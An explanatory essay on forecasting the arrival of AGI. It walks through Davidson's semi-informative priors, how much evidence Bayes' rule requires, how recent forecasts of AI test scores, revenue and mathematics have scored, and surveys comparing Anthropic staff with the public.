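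Even if the joke that AGI is always 20 years away were entirely true, it wouldn't make AGI less likely. If people say "20 years" whatever the evidence, their forecasts contain no information and give readers no reason to change their prior. The pattern also fits some current forecasts better than others. LEAP's panel gave a median of 2050 and the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 2047, both 24 years away at the time, but Kokotajlo's median of 2030 is much closer than the pattern would predict.

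Armstrong and Sotala have a stronger argument that doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. Experts tend to judge well when they repeat similar tasks and quickly learn whether they were right. People who forecast AGI can do neither. Forecasting is even harder if AGI needs new insights as well as steady work. Armstrong and Sotala's example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician found with Claude's help 14 years later.

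This is a reason to give wide ranges. In a later study, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh draw that conclusion for every kind of AI prediction, so the conclusion applies to confident sceptics too.

### Denials that failed

Sceptics have also been wrong. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) notes that many philosophical arguments against AI from the 1960s and 1970s failed as the technology improved. The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that a theorem in logic ruled out machine intelligence. He also seemed to argue that machines could not learn, though he admitted that some programs had already learned to play games.

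Recent sceptics have made similar mistakes. Williams points out that in 2022 superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and that AI did so in July 2025.

Dreyfus's case is more instructive than Taube's, because much of his criticism was right. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus correctly identified what was wrong with the methods of the 1960s. But Dreyfus often wrote that a "digital computer" couldn't do something when he meant a computer programmed with those methods. Researchers later found other methods. If LeCun is right about what language models lack, they may do so again.

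Counting failed predictions is not a fair way to compare sceptics with enthusiasts. A prediction of AGI by 1985 fails if 1985 ends without it, but a prediction that nobody will ever build AGI fails only if somebody does. So far, the sceptics' failed predictions have mostly been about particular things AI could not do, and the enthusiasts' have mostly been about when AGI would arrive.

Some sceptics reject forecasts of superhuman AI altogether. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi calls the claim that AI is likely to become smarter than people by 2030 "completely baseless", because nobody can say exactly what steps a machine would take to build a smarter one. Häggström (2026) replies in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* that this argument would rule out forecasting any invention until somebody knew how to make it. In 1957 nobody could have written a program that would beat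 the world chess champion, but it was reasonable to expect that somebody eventually would.

### Treating each year as a trial

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021) uses a simple model to estimate how much 70 years of failed attempts to build AGI should lower the chance that somebody will build it in the next ten. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who learns each year only how much effort researchers have put into AI and whether they have built AGI.

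The model treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Suppose that in 1956 this person gives the first year a chance of 1/K. Every failure suggests that the task is harder than it might have been. In the version of the model that Davidson mostly uses, the chance of success in the next year, after n failed years, is 1/(K + n). The chance of failure is therefore (K + n − 1)/(K + n). Multiplying the chances of failure for the next m years cancels almost every term, which leaves:

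chance of AGI within m years = 1 − (K + n − 1) ÷ (K + n + m − 1)

By the end of 2026 researchers had been trying for 70 years, so n is 70. For the next ten years, m is 10.

| K | Chance within ten years, as seen in 1956 | Chance within ten years, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 12% |
| 100 | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |

Setting K at 2 gives a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Davidson rejects this rule for AGI because it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, and ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly.

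The table shows that past failure matters much less than people tend to assume. It drastically lowers the forecast of someone who expected AGI almost immediately, but hardly changes the forecast of someone who started at 1 in 300, because they expected decades of failure anyway. For the forecast for the next ten years to be below 1%, K has to be more than about 920. Anyone that sceptical would have thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take more than 900 years, and they need a reason for that belief besides the failures since.

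Davidson chooses K by comparing AGI with four groups of other achievements. The last column of this table applies his estimates to the ten years after 2026.

| What he compares AGI with | Chance of success in the first year | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build | 1/300 on a cautious estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one | 2.6% to 7.8% |
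| Transformative technologies that scientists are trying to build now | Below 1/100 | Below 5.6% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 4.0% |

He considers all four arguments weak, and settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 with a best guess of 1/300.

Critics can reasonably object to the whole approach. A reader commenting on *grokking semi informative priors over ai timelines*, a visual guide to the model, called it "useless" because AI research had no clear "first trial". The chance of success also can't have been the same every year, since AGI was more likely in 1970 than in 1957. Davidson tested a more realistic version in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After about 50 years of failure, this version gave yearly chances within a factor of two of the simple model's.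 The choice of K matters far more and depends largely on judgment.

### Counting researchers or computation

A year of AI research in 2026 involves far more people and computing power than a year in 1966, so it may be wrong to count both as one trial. Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers had worked on AI, and each 1% increase in the most computation anyone had used to develop an AI system. In 2021, his central estimates for AGI by 2036 were:

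- 4% when he counted calendar years
- 8% when he counted researchers' work
- 15% when he counted computation

The estimates rise mainly because he expected both researchers' work and computation to grow quickly, which means more trials in the period. By his figures, the largest amount of computation grew by nearly 18 orders of magnitude between 1956 and 2020, or tenfold every 3.6 years. At the fourfold annual growth that Todd reports, it grows tenfold every 1.7 years, so trials now come about twice as fast.

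The 15% estimate also depends on when Davidson starts counting. Some versions start only once researchers could afford roughly as much computation as a human brain uses, on the theory that earlier attempts had no chance. This removes most of the failures. At the other extreme, the count could start in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate work since then. Davidson counts those seven thousand years as only about 140 to 220 modern ones, because technology improved so slowly for most of that time.

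Davidson combined the different versions and gave AGI an 8% chance by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. He warned that this estimate left out almost everything people knew about AI itself. In 2021 that omission probably made the near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. Ruling out AGI before the end of 2025 cut the central estimate from 8% to 4.6%. Five years later, the same omission may make the estimates too low, because they ignore AI agents that do a day's programming.

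### Choosing what to compare AI with

People who argue from priors have to decide which past events resemble advanced AI, and this choice can largely determine the result. If two events, the invention of agriculture and the Industrial Revolution, have transformed human life as much as advanced AI might, the rate is two in about 10,000 years, or 0.2% per decade. Davidson instead assumes that such events are more likely in years with more technological progress, which gives an upper limit of 1/130 a year, or about 7% per decade. That limit is more than 30 times the first figure, though both calculations use the same two events.

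Other comparisons favour an early date. Davidson lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields reached in a median time of 75 years. AI research will be 75 years old in 2031. He warns that the list is biased because it includes only successes and would omit a field that failed after 200 years.

Each side can also call the other's forecast extraordinary. A sceptic would see AI that does a year's work by itself as an astonishing break with history. Someone who follows METR's measurements would see it as the continuation of a trend that has held since 2019, and would want an explanation if the trend ended abruptly. Armstrong and Sotala call Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, a "wildly successful prediction", and it also came from extending a trend. But using METR's trend to predict when AI will automate coding requires guessing what time horizon an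 automated coder would need, and Moore's law required no similar guess.

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent debates about AI's future are mostly philosophical disagreements about the history of technological change rather than about the technology. Their case is good on the question they focus on, whether AGI would transform society. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity, Kokotajlo compares it with the Industrial Revolution, and no experiment can show which comparison is better. But people also disagree about how quickly time horizons are growing and how much AI speeds up research, which they can settle by measuring.

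A sensible response is to give some weight to several comparisons, as Davidson does. Most of the comparisons above imply a 1% to 12% chance of AGI within ten years, before accounting for what AI can do now.

### How much evidence it takes

Bayes' rule gives the strength of evidence needed to overcome a prior:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. A prior of 3% means odds of 3 to 97. Raising that probability to 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 97 ÷ 3, or about 32.

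| Prior | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|
| 12% | 7 |
| 5.6% | 17 |
| 3% | 32 |
| 0.2% | 499 |

A ratio of 32 is high but not unusual. Apple releases new iPhones about once a year, so the chance of a release on any particular day is well under 1%, but if the company announces the date, everyone rightly becomes almost certain. Davidson gives this as a case in which a prior like his would be useless, because much better evidence is available. He says the same of goals for which people can measure their progress and its rate. Much of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and his critics is about whether AGI is such a goal.

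To apply the rule to AGI, a reader has to estimate how likely AI would be to have reached its present abilities if AGI were more than ten years away. If a reader puts that chance at 10%, and at 80% if AGI will arrive within ten years, the ratio is 8, which raises a prior of 3% to about 20%. To reach 50%, the reader would have to lower the 10% to about 2.5%. LeCun would presumably choose a much higher figure, since he thinks language models can excel at programming and mathematics without being close to human-level intelligence. At 40%, the ratio is only 2 and the result is about 6%.

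Five independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't, would multiply the odds by 32. But longer time horizons, better coding agents and new mathematical proofs all come partly from training models on problems with checkable answers, so a reader who counts each of them in full is counting some of the same evidence three times. If the five pieces together count as only two independent ones, they multiply the odds by four, and a prior of 3% rises to 11%.

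## How recent forecasts have scored

Readers who can't settle on a prior can compare forecasters' track records instead. People on every side have made predictions about AI whose dates have passed, and several groups have graded them. Forecasts of AI's test scores and revenue have mostly been too low. But public claims that AI would soon take over some kind of work have mostly been too early, and forecasters who expected little effect on GDP and employment by now have been right.

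### Test scores

The broadest grading exercise comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). In 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics made forecasts on 172 questions, of which 38 had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group gave to what AI went on to achieve on four tests:

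| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and their largest error was on the Olympiad. When an event happens, a forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and a forecast of 8.6% gets 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would get.

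The experts forecast AI more accurately than the superforecasters did, but perhaps only because they expected faster progress in general. The same tendency made their forecasts about green technology less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

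Individuals in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but still didn't beat the rule that trends continue. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* had cited a similar result from politics, where a long-term study found that experts' predictions were less accurate than crude statistical extrapolation.

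People who already expected fast progress came much closer. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked for forecasts of the year ahead and got answers from 421 people, most of whom it had reached through X and its newsletter. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, so they were far more bullish than the researchers AI Impacts surveys. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the best scores at the end of the year:

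| Test | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

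These forecasters were almost exactly right about two tests, too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on the other two. Their forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Some had doubted that companies would publish high scores, because good results would suggest that a model could carry out cyberattacks. Others had argued that the test was hard, without looking at how quickly scores were already rising.

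People who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher scores than the rest, but they were no more accurate. People who expected it later were slightly more accurate, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

LEAP's experts were more cautious and did worse. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and that only 23% of experts expected it to reach 90%. The median member of the public expected 50%. AI reached 94% in September 2026. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and expected faster progress than most members, had forecast 32% for the end of 2026.

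In late 2025 the panel also forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of 15. Earlier models had each solved at most one, but together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the number that AI could solve. Small tests can mislead, but the forecast was still too low, because Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

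In April and May 2026, the panel's experts expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the public expected 3 hours. But the Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts' forecast may still prove close, since the highest published figure was about the same in September, though by then METR's tasks could barely measure longer horizons.

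Todd gives two reasons for forecasting too little progress in 2025. Progress had sped up the year before, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the faster new one, but the faster trend continued. Todd had also treated equal gains in percentage points as equal amounts of progress, although going from 2% to 4% on a test takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

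A forecaster can correct the second mistake by extending the trend in the odds of a right answer instead of the trend in the score. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2%, just before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, to 40.7% at the end of 2025, which multiplied the odds by about 34. Multiplying the odds by 34 again would take the score to 96% at the end of 2026, whereas adding the same number of percentage points again would take it only to 79%. The 96% forecast looks excellent now. But the method leaves a lot to judgment, because starting from o3's own score of 24% would have shown the odds only doubling in 2025 and given a forecast of 60%.

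### Famous mathematical problems

Forecasters' largest error, measured in years, was about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast.

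LEAP's panel did better, but how much better depends on the question. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts and 58 superforecasters in August and September 2025 on the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The median expert answered 60%, which gives a respectable Brier score of 0.16. But OpenAI published its solution at the end of the first year, and spreading the 60% evenly over the 15 years would have given that year only about 4%. Murphy and colleagues found that the experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter giving more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%.

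A few people had expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem sooner. *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor's collection of dated claims, records that the AI developer Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve one in 2025. OpenAI's solution came about nine months after the end of that year. McLau would get a Brier score of 0.36 for 2025, where 0 is perfect. A researcher who gave it no chance in 2025 and expected it in 2054 would get a perfect score, although McLau was far closer to the true date.

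Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians would probably emerge within a year. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems. Todd counts Schmidt among the few who expected this. Todd had given a 7% chance that a Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2027.

### Revenue, jobs and growth

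Even the bullish forecasters in AI Digest's survey expected too little revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 (what they would earn in a year at their rate at that time) was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, while Epoch AI estimates that the true figure was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, so even starting from $6.4 billion they would have forecast at most $19.2 billion.

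Two revenue forecasts were also too low the next year. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 was, if anything, too high.

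AI use at work also grew slightly faster than expected. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. They were right that GDP and employment would show no large effect by now. Todd wrote in March 2025 that most of the economy would continue "pretty much as normal for a while".

Forecasts of no change are usually easy to get right, as the XPT's simple rule showed, but some people got this one wrong. Taylor quotes a popular online commentator who thought that an improved version of Manus, an AI agent, would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. In AI Digest's survey, the median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. Some respondents with the highest forecasts had expected many people to lose their jobs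 to AI.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that AI is becoming more impressive as fast as the near-term forecasters predict, but more useful only as fast as their critics predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports this, with revenue as a possible exception. That exception is large, because AI revenue grew faster than almost anyone predicted. But the correct forecasts about GDP and jobs don't support the critics much either, because Todd, who thinks AGI may come soon, made the same forecasts.

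### Claims that came too early

Taylor's collection, *2025 in AI predictions*, gives a very different impression from Todd's review. Of the 12 predictions about 2025 that it grades, nine overestimated AI and only one, Taylor's own, underestimated it. Marcus correctly predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks on a list he had drawn up with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage.

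*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, also tracks 11 of what it calls the "loudest" public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five of them and judged only one correct, the prediction that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Two of the four misses came from heads of AI companies and one from Musk, who had guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025.

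The fourth forecast came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. Hinton drew a conclusion about the whole profession from one skill, reading scans. Radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out some procedures on patients, so better software for reading scans needn't make them obsolete. Anyone who now argues that AI's programming ability will end programmers' jobs has to show that the other parts of the job won't keep programmers employed.

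In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The prediction had not come true by September 2025. It has since come true inside Anthropic, but it covered more than one company. Taylor also doubts that counting lines of code is a sensible way to judge the prediction.

Sam Altman's prediction is harder to grade because it gave no probability. He wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and noticeably change what companies produce. The AI Forecast Ledger still counts this as a miss.

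Todd judges company leaders much more kindly and thinks they were only a little too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they said would happen in six months took between six and 18. The verdicts differ mainly because Taylor's and the ledger's are based on whether a prediction came true on time, while Todd's is based on how late it was. An employer deciding whether to hire programmers next year needs to know whether a prediction will come true on time. For a forecast of AGI, the length of the delay matters more, since AGI that came two years late would still change the world. If delays were proportionally the same for a leader who expects AGI in three years, it would take between three and nine. But there is no good reason to expect that, because AGI may need things that writing code doesn't.

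Some predictions about 2026 can now be graded too. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, said in 2025 that AI would probably do any job on a computer better, faster and more cheaply by the next year. This has not happened, since the best models still met none of Epoch's staff standards in November. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, predicted that models would work for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. On METR's measure, they could do half of eight-hour tasks by March, but even the best model reached 80% reliability only on tasks of up to about three hours. Whether Schrittwieser was right depends on how reliable the models have to be.

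Predictions of fast AI progress are sometimes right. In 2025 the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one or two years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. Cowen seems to have been right, since several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters on the institute's own test by July 2026, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

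Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of forecasters has held so far, but barely. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in spring 2025, and the 2026 margin is far too small to rule out chance.

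### Scenarios and lists of tasks

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it contained many dated numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that events overall were moving at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario. At that pace, something the scenario has happening after ten months would take about 15. In July they raised the estimate to about 75% as more data came in, and Todd cites a later range of 70% to 90%.

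Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario in 2025, but OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October, about four months later than in the scenario. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose much more slowly than in the scenario, which had them going from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best model reached 74.5%. Lifland and Kokotajlo judge most of the scenario's descriptions accurate. As it predicted, companies advertised agents as personal assistants that could order food or book a trip, but few people used these assistants, and programming agents did much better.

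The overall figure depends on choices made by the graders, Lifland and Kokotajlo. They grouped the predictions by subject and got a pace of between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. METR's time horizon is moving at 104% of the pace in a central run of the graders' original model, but at 66% of the pace on the graph they published by mistake. Lifland and Kokotajlo disclose all of this and have published their spreadsheet, so readers can recalculate the figure using other choices.

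They also used the result to forecast that, at 65% of the scenario's pace, the stretch from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in chips and staff, they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. But the predictions they graded were about a fairly ordinary year, and the pace of that year is little evidence of how fast a feedback loop that hadn't started would run.

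Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He and his co-writers concede that it got much wrong, but they credit it with predicting that models would reason step by step, that companies would spend $100 million on a single training run, and that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips. The list is impressive, but they chose it themselves and had an interest in making the scenario look accurate. The scenario attached no probabilities to its events, so nobody can give it a Brier score.

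Cotra's predictions for 2026 did have probabilities. In January she named an easier task and a harder one in each of five fields, and gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year and a 20% chance for each harder one. She scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence (2026):

| Field | Task she gave 80% | Status in August | Task she gave 20% | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
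| Playing games | Play a game like *Pokémon* as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player who has had 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Organising | Plan a child's birthday party | Unclear | Plan a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph of instructions | On track | Make a film of over ten minutes that resembles a festival entry | Possible by December |
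| Designing games | Make a two-hour story game as good as the worst on sale | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text game as good as the best | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper good enough for a top journal | Done in spirit |

Cotra calls the journal paper milestone ambiguous because AI had produced the mathematics, but critics doubted that it could explain the work well enough to write the paper. She concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

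Her probabilities look better than that suggests. If they were well calibrated, AI should do about five of the ten tasks by the end of the year (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). It had done four by mid-August, counting the doubtful cases. Even if it does two or three more by December, a total of six or seven would not be surprising if her probabilities were right.

### Ranges that were too narrow

Overconfidence in forecasts can be visible before anyone knows the outcome. Nicholas Carlini asked readers of his website to answer 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030 with ranges they were 90% sure contained the truth. If the readers were well calibrated, about nine in ten of those ranges would contain it. But on one question, about how AI would rank in a programming contest, Carlini (2025) found that no possible result would fall within more than half of the ranges.

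This is possible because the ranges were narrow and far apart. Suppose three forecasters each give a range that they are 90% sure contains the share of contestants AI will beat. Ana says 10% to 30%, Ben says 50% to 70%, and Carla says 90% to 99%. These ranges don't overlap, so at least two of the three will be wrong. Any of them could be sure of being right by answering 0% to 100%.

Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AI to put everyone out of work and among people who thought it was a fad. Some of the low forecasts of how AI would do against contestants were probably wrong when submitted, because even their highest figures implied that AI would lose to most contestants, and OpenAI's o1 could probably already beat half of them. A few respondents were 90% sure that the most valuable AI companies would be worth between $300 billion and $500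 billion. OpenAI reached the top of that range in October 2025.

Murphy and colleagues found that 49% of the total variation in the LEAP panel's forecasts came from the uncertainty that individual panellists expressed and 51% from differences between them. A reader who adopts one expert's range therefore leaves out about half of the panel's uncertainty.

### What the scores can prove

Timing explains part of the difference between Todd's results and Taylor's. A forecast that AI will reach some score by 2030 can be shown to be too slow as soon as AI reaches that score, but it can't be shown to be too fast until 2030 is over. Suppose forecasters expect ten milestones in 2030, but five arrive in 2026 and five in 2035. Someone reviewing the forecasts at the end of 2026 would find five that were too slow and none that were too fast, even though the errors are evenly split. LEAP's forecasts for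 2030 and the surveyed researchers' date of 2054 are open to this bias. Claims like Amodei's have the opposite problem, because a prediction that something will happen within six months is very unlikely to prove too slow.

Forecasts for a fixed date that has passed avoid both problems. In those forecasts, the XPT's superforecasters and experts expected much less of AI than it achieved. The bullish group in AI Digest's survey was roughly right about test scores but predicted far too little revenue. So general forecasters did underestimate AI, but by less than a comparison of 2054 with 2026 suggests.

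Graders also choose which forecasts to revisit. Taylor points out that people who make striking predictions about the next year or two are more likely to expect a lot from AI, so any collection of such predictions will include many that expected things too soon. Tournaments reduce this problem by fixing their questions in advance and grading all of them, but somebody still has to choose the questions. Planned Obsolescence notes that Cotra picked tasks for her own list that were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier for AI.

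Even a fair sample of questions may provide less evidence than its size suggests. On the four AI tests in the XPT, the experts assigned the actual outcomes about two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying these ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. But the results all came from the same improvement in language models, and if they count as one piece of evidence, the odds are nearer 3 to 1. Epoch AI found that scores on the tests in AI Digest's survey are also correlated, perhaps because the tests all measure the same general ability.

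The larger difficulty is inferring the date of AGI from next year's test scores. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between XPT participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their long-run forecasts of disasters, including those caused by AI. That comparison was about risks and not AGI dates, but AI Digest's survey, which is more relevant to dates, found no clear difference in accuracy between people who expected HLMI before 2030 and people who expected it later. *AI 2027*'s accuracy doesn't favor its writers over Narayanan and Kapoor either, because the two camps had found no strong disagreements about the next few years.

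Good forecasting on ordinary questions may not carry over to unusual ones. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the crowd's probabilities implied, but forecasts in some very important areas were consistently too high or too low. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) raises the same problem for AI forecasting systems, which now match the best human forecasters on traditional questions. Nobody yet knows how quickly their performance declines on other kinds.

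The misses may still be a reason to expect AGI sooner. LEAP's median expert expected AI to need about five years to reach 75% on FrontierMath, and it took little more than one. Cutting the wait for AGI in the same proportion would move the panel's median from 2050 to about 2031, but that assumes AGI depends only on what FrontierMath measures. Another possibility is that half of the 24-year wait is for abilities that tests measure well and half is for other things, such as reliability in messy work. If the first half goes twice as fast as expected and the second half doesn't change, the wait falls to 18 years, which gives 2044. Even that correction may be too large, because the panel gave its date in spring 2026, when many of these misses were already public.

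People who follow the evidence closely have revised their forecasts both up and down. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a forecaster lowered the chance that AI research would be fully automated before 2028, because the unusually fast progress that had seemed quite possible for 2025 had not happened. Redwood later nearly doubled its estimate for the end of 2028. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra doubts that AI managing some tasks earlier than expected should automatically raise her probabilities for much larger milestones.

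LEAP may eventually give better evidence because it surveys the same people repeatedly. Sarma and colleagues think this could help identify which experts respond best to new information. The XPT also includes a question about AGI itself: whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one, which is very weak evidence.

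## Whether the near-term view is fringe or mainstream

Track records can't yet show who is right about AGI, so both sides also argue about who holds which view. Critics describe the near-term view as the belief of a small group in and around AI companies, and its supporters reply by naming famous scientists who share it. People in this argument mix up three questions: how many experts hold the view, how seriously companies and governments take it, and whether either fact makes it more likely to be true.

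### How many experts hold it

In August 2026, Sacher and colleagues asked 1,334 Anthropic staff and 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions. The sample sizes and the figures for working time and growth come from a summary on the Korean forum PyTorchKR, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

| Measure | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
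| Think AI could handle four fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% among workers | 75% |
| Say a task suited to AI now takes a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| Median US economic growth in 2030 implied by their answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

Sacher and colleagues calculated the growth figures by putting each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model; nobody predicted them directly. Even the public's 5.4% is far above normal US growth, so the typical American in this survey expects a lot from AI.

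The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now, and they saw a similar link between AI doing more of their own work and higher unemployment. They disagreed about how fast AI will improve. The questions about people's own jobs probably exaggerate the gap, because many Anthropic staff write software, which AI does unusually well. An engineer who expects AI to do 80% of an engineer's work by 2030 and a nurse who expects it to do 20% of a nurse's could have the same views about AI. The Nobel question is a fairer comparison because everyone was judging the same event.

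An AI could make a great discovery without being AGI, so the 91% figure doesn't show that nearly all of Anthropic's staff hold the near-term view. Within about three months of the survey, AI had helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, but the best models still didn't meet Epoch AI's staff standard on any of its tasks.

In a February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, 59 people invited to a summit on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or its control over its future) gave the year by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving. AGI here meant AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone used it. The median answer was 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. Some respondents said they would have given earlier dates if the definition had covered only computer work.

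These dates are far earlier than the medians of 2047 and 2050 in the broader expert surveys. But even though the safety leaders were selected for their concern about advanced AI, only 22% of them gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2030, compared with 73% by 2035.

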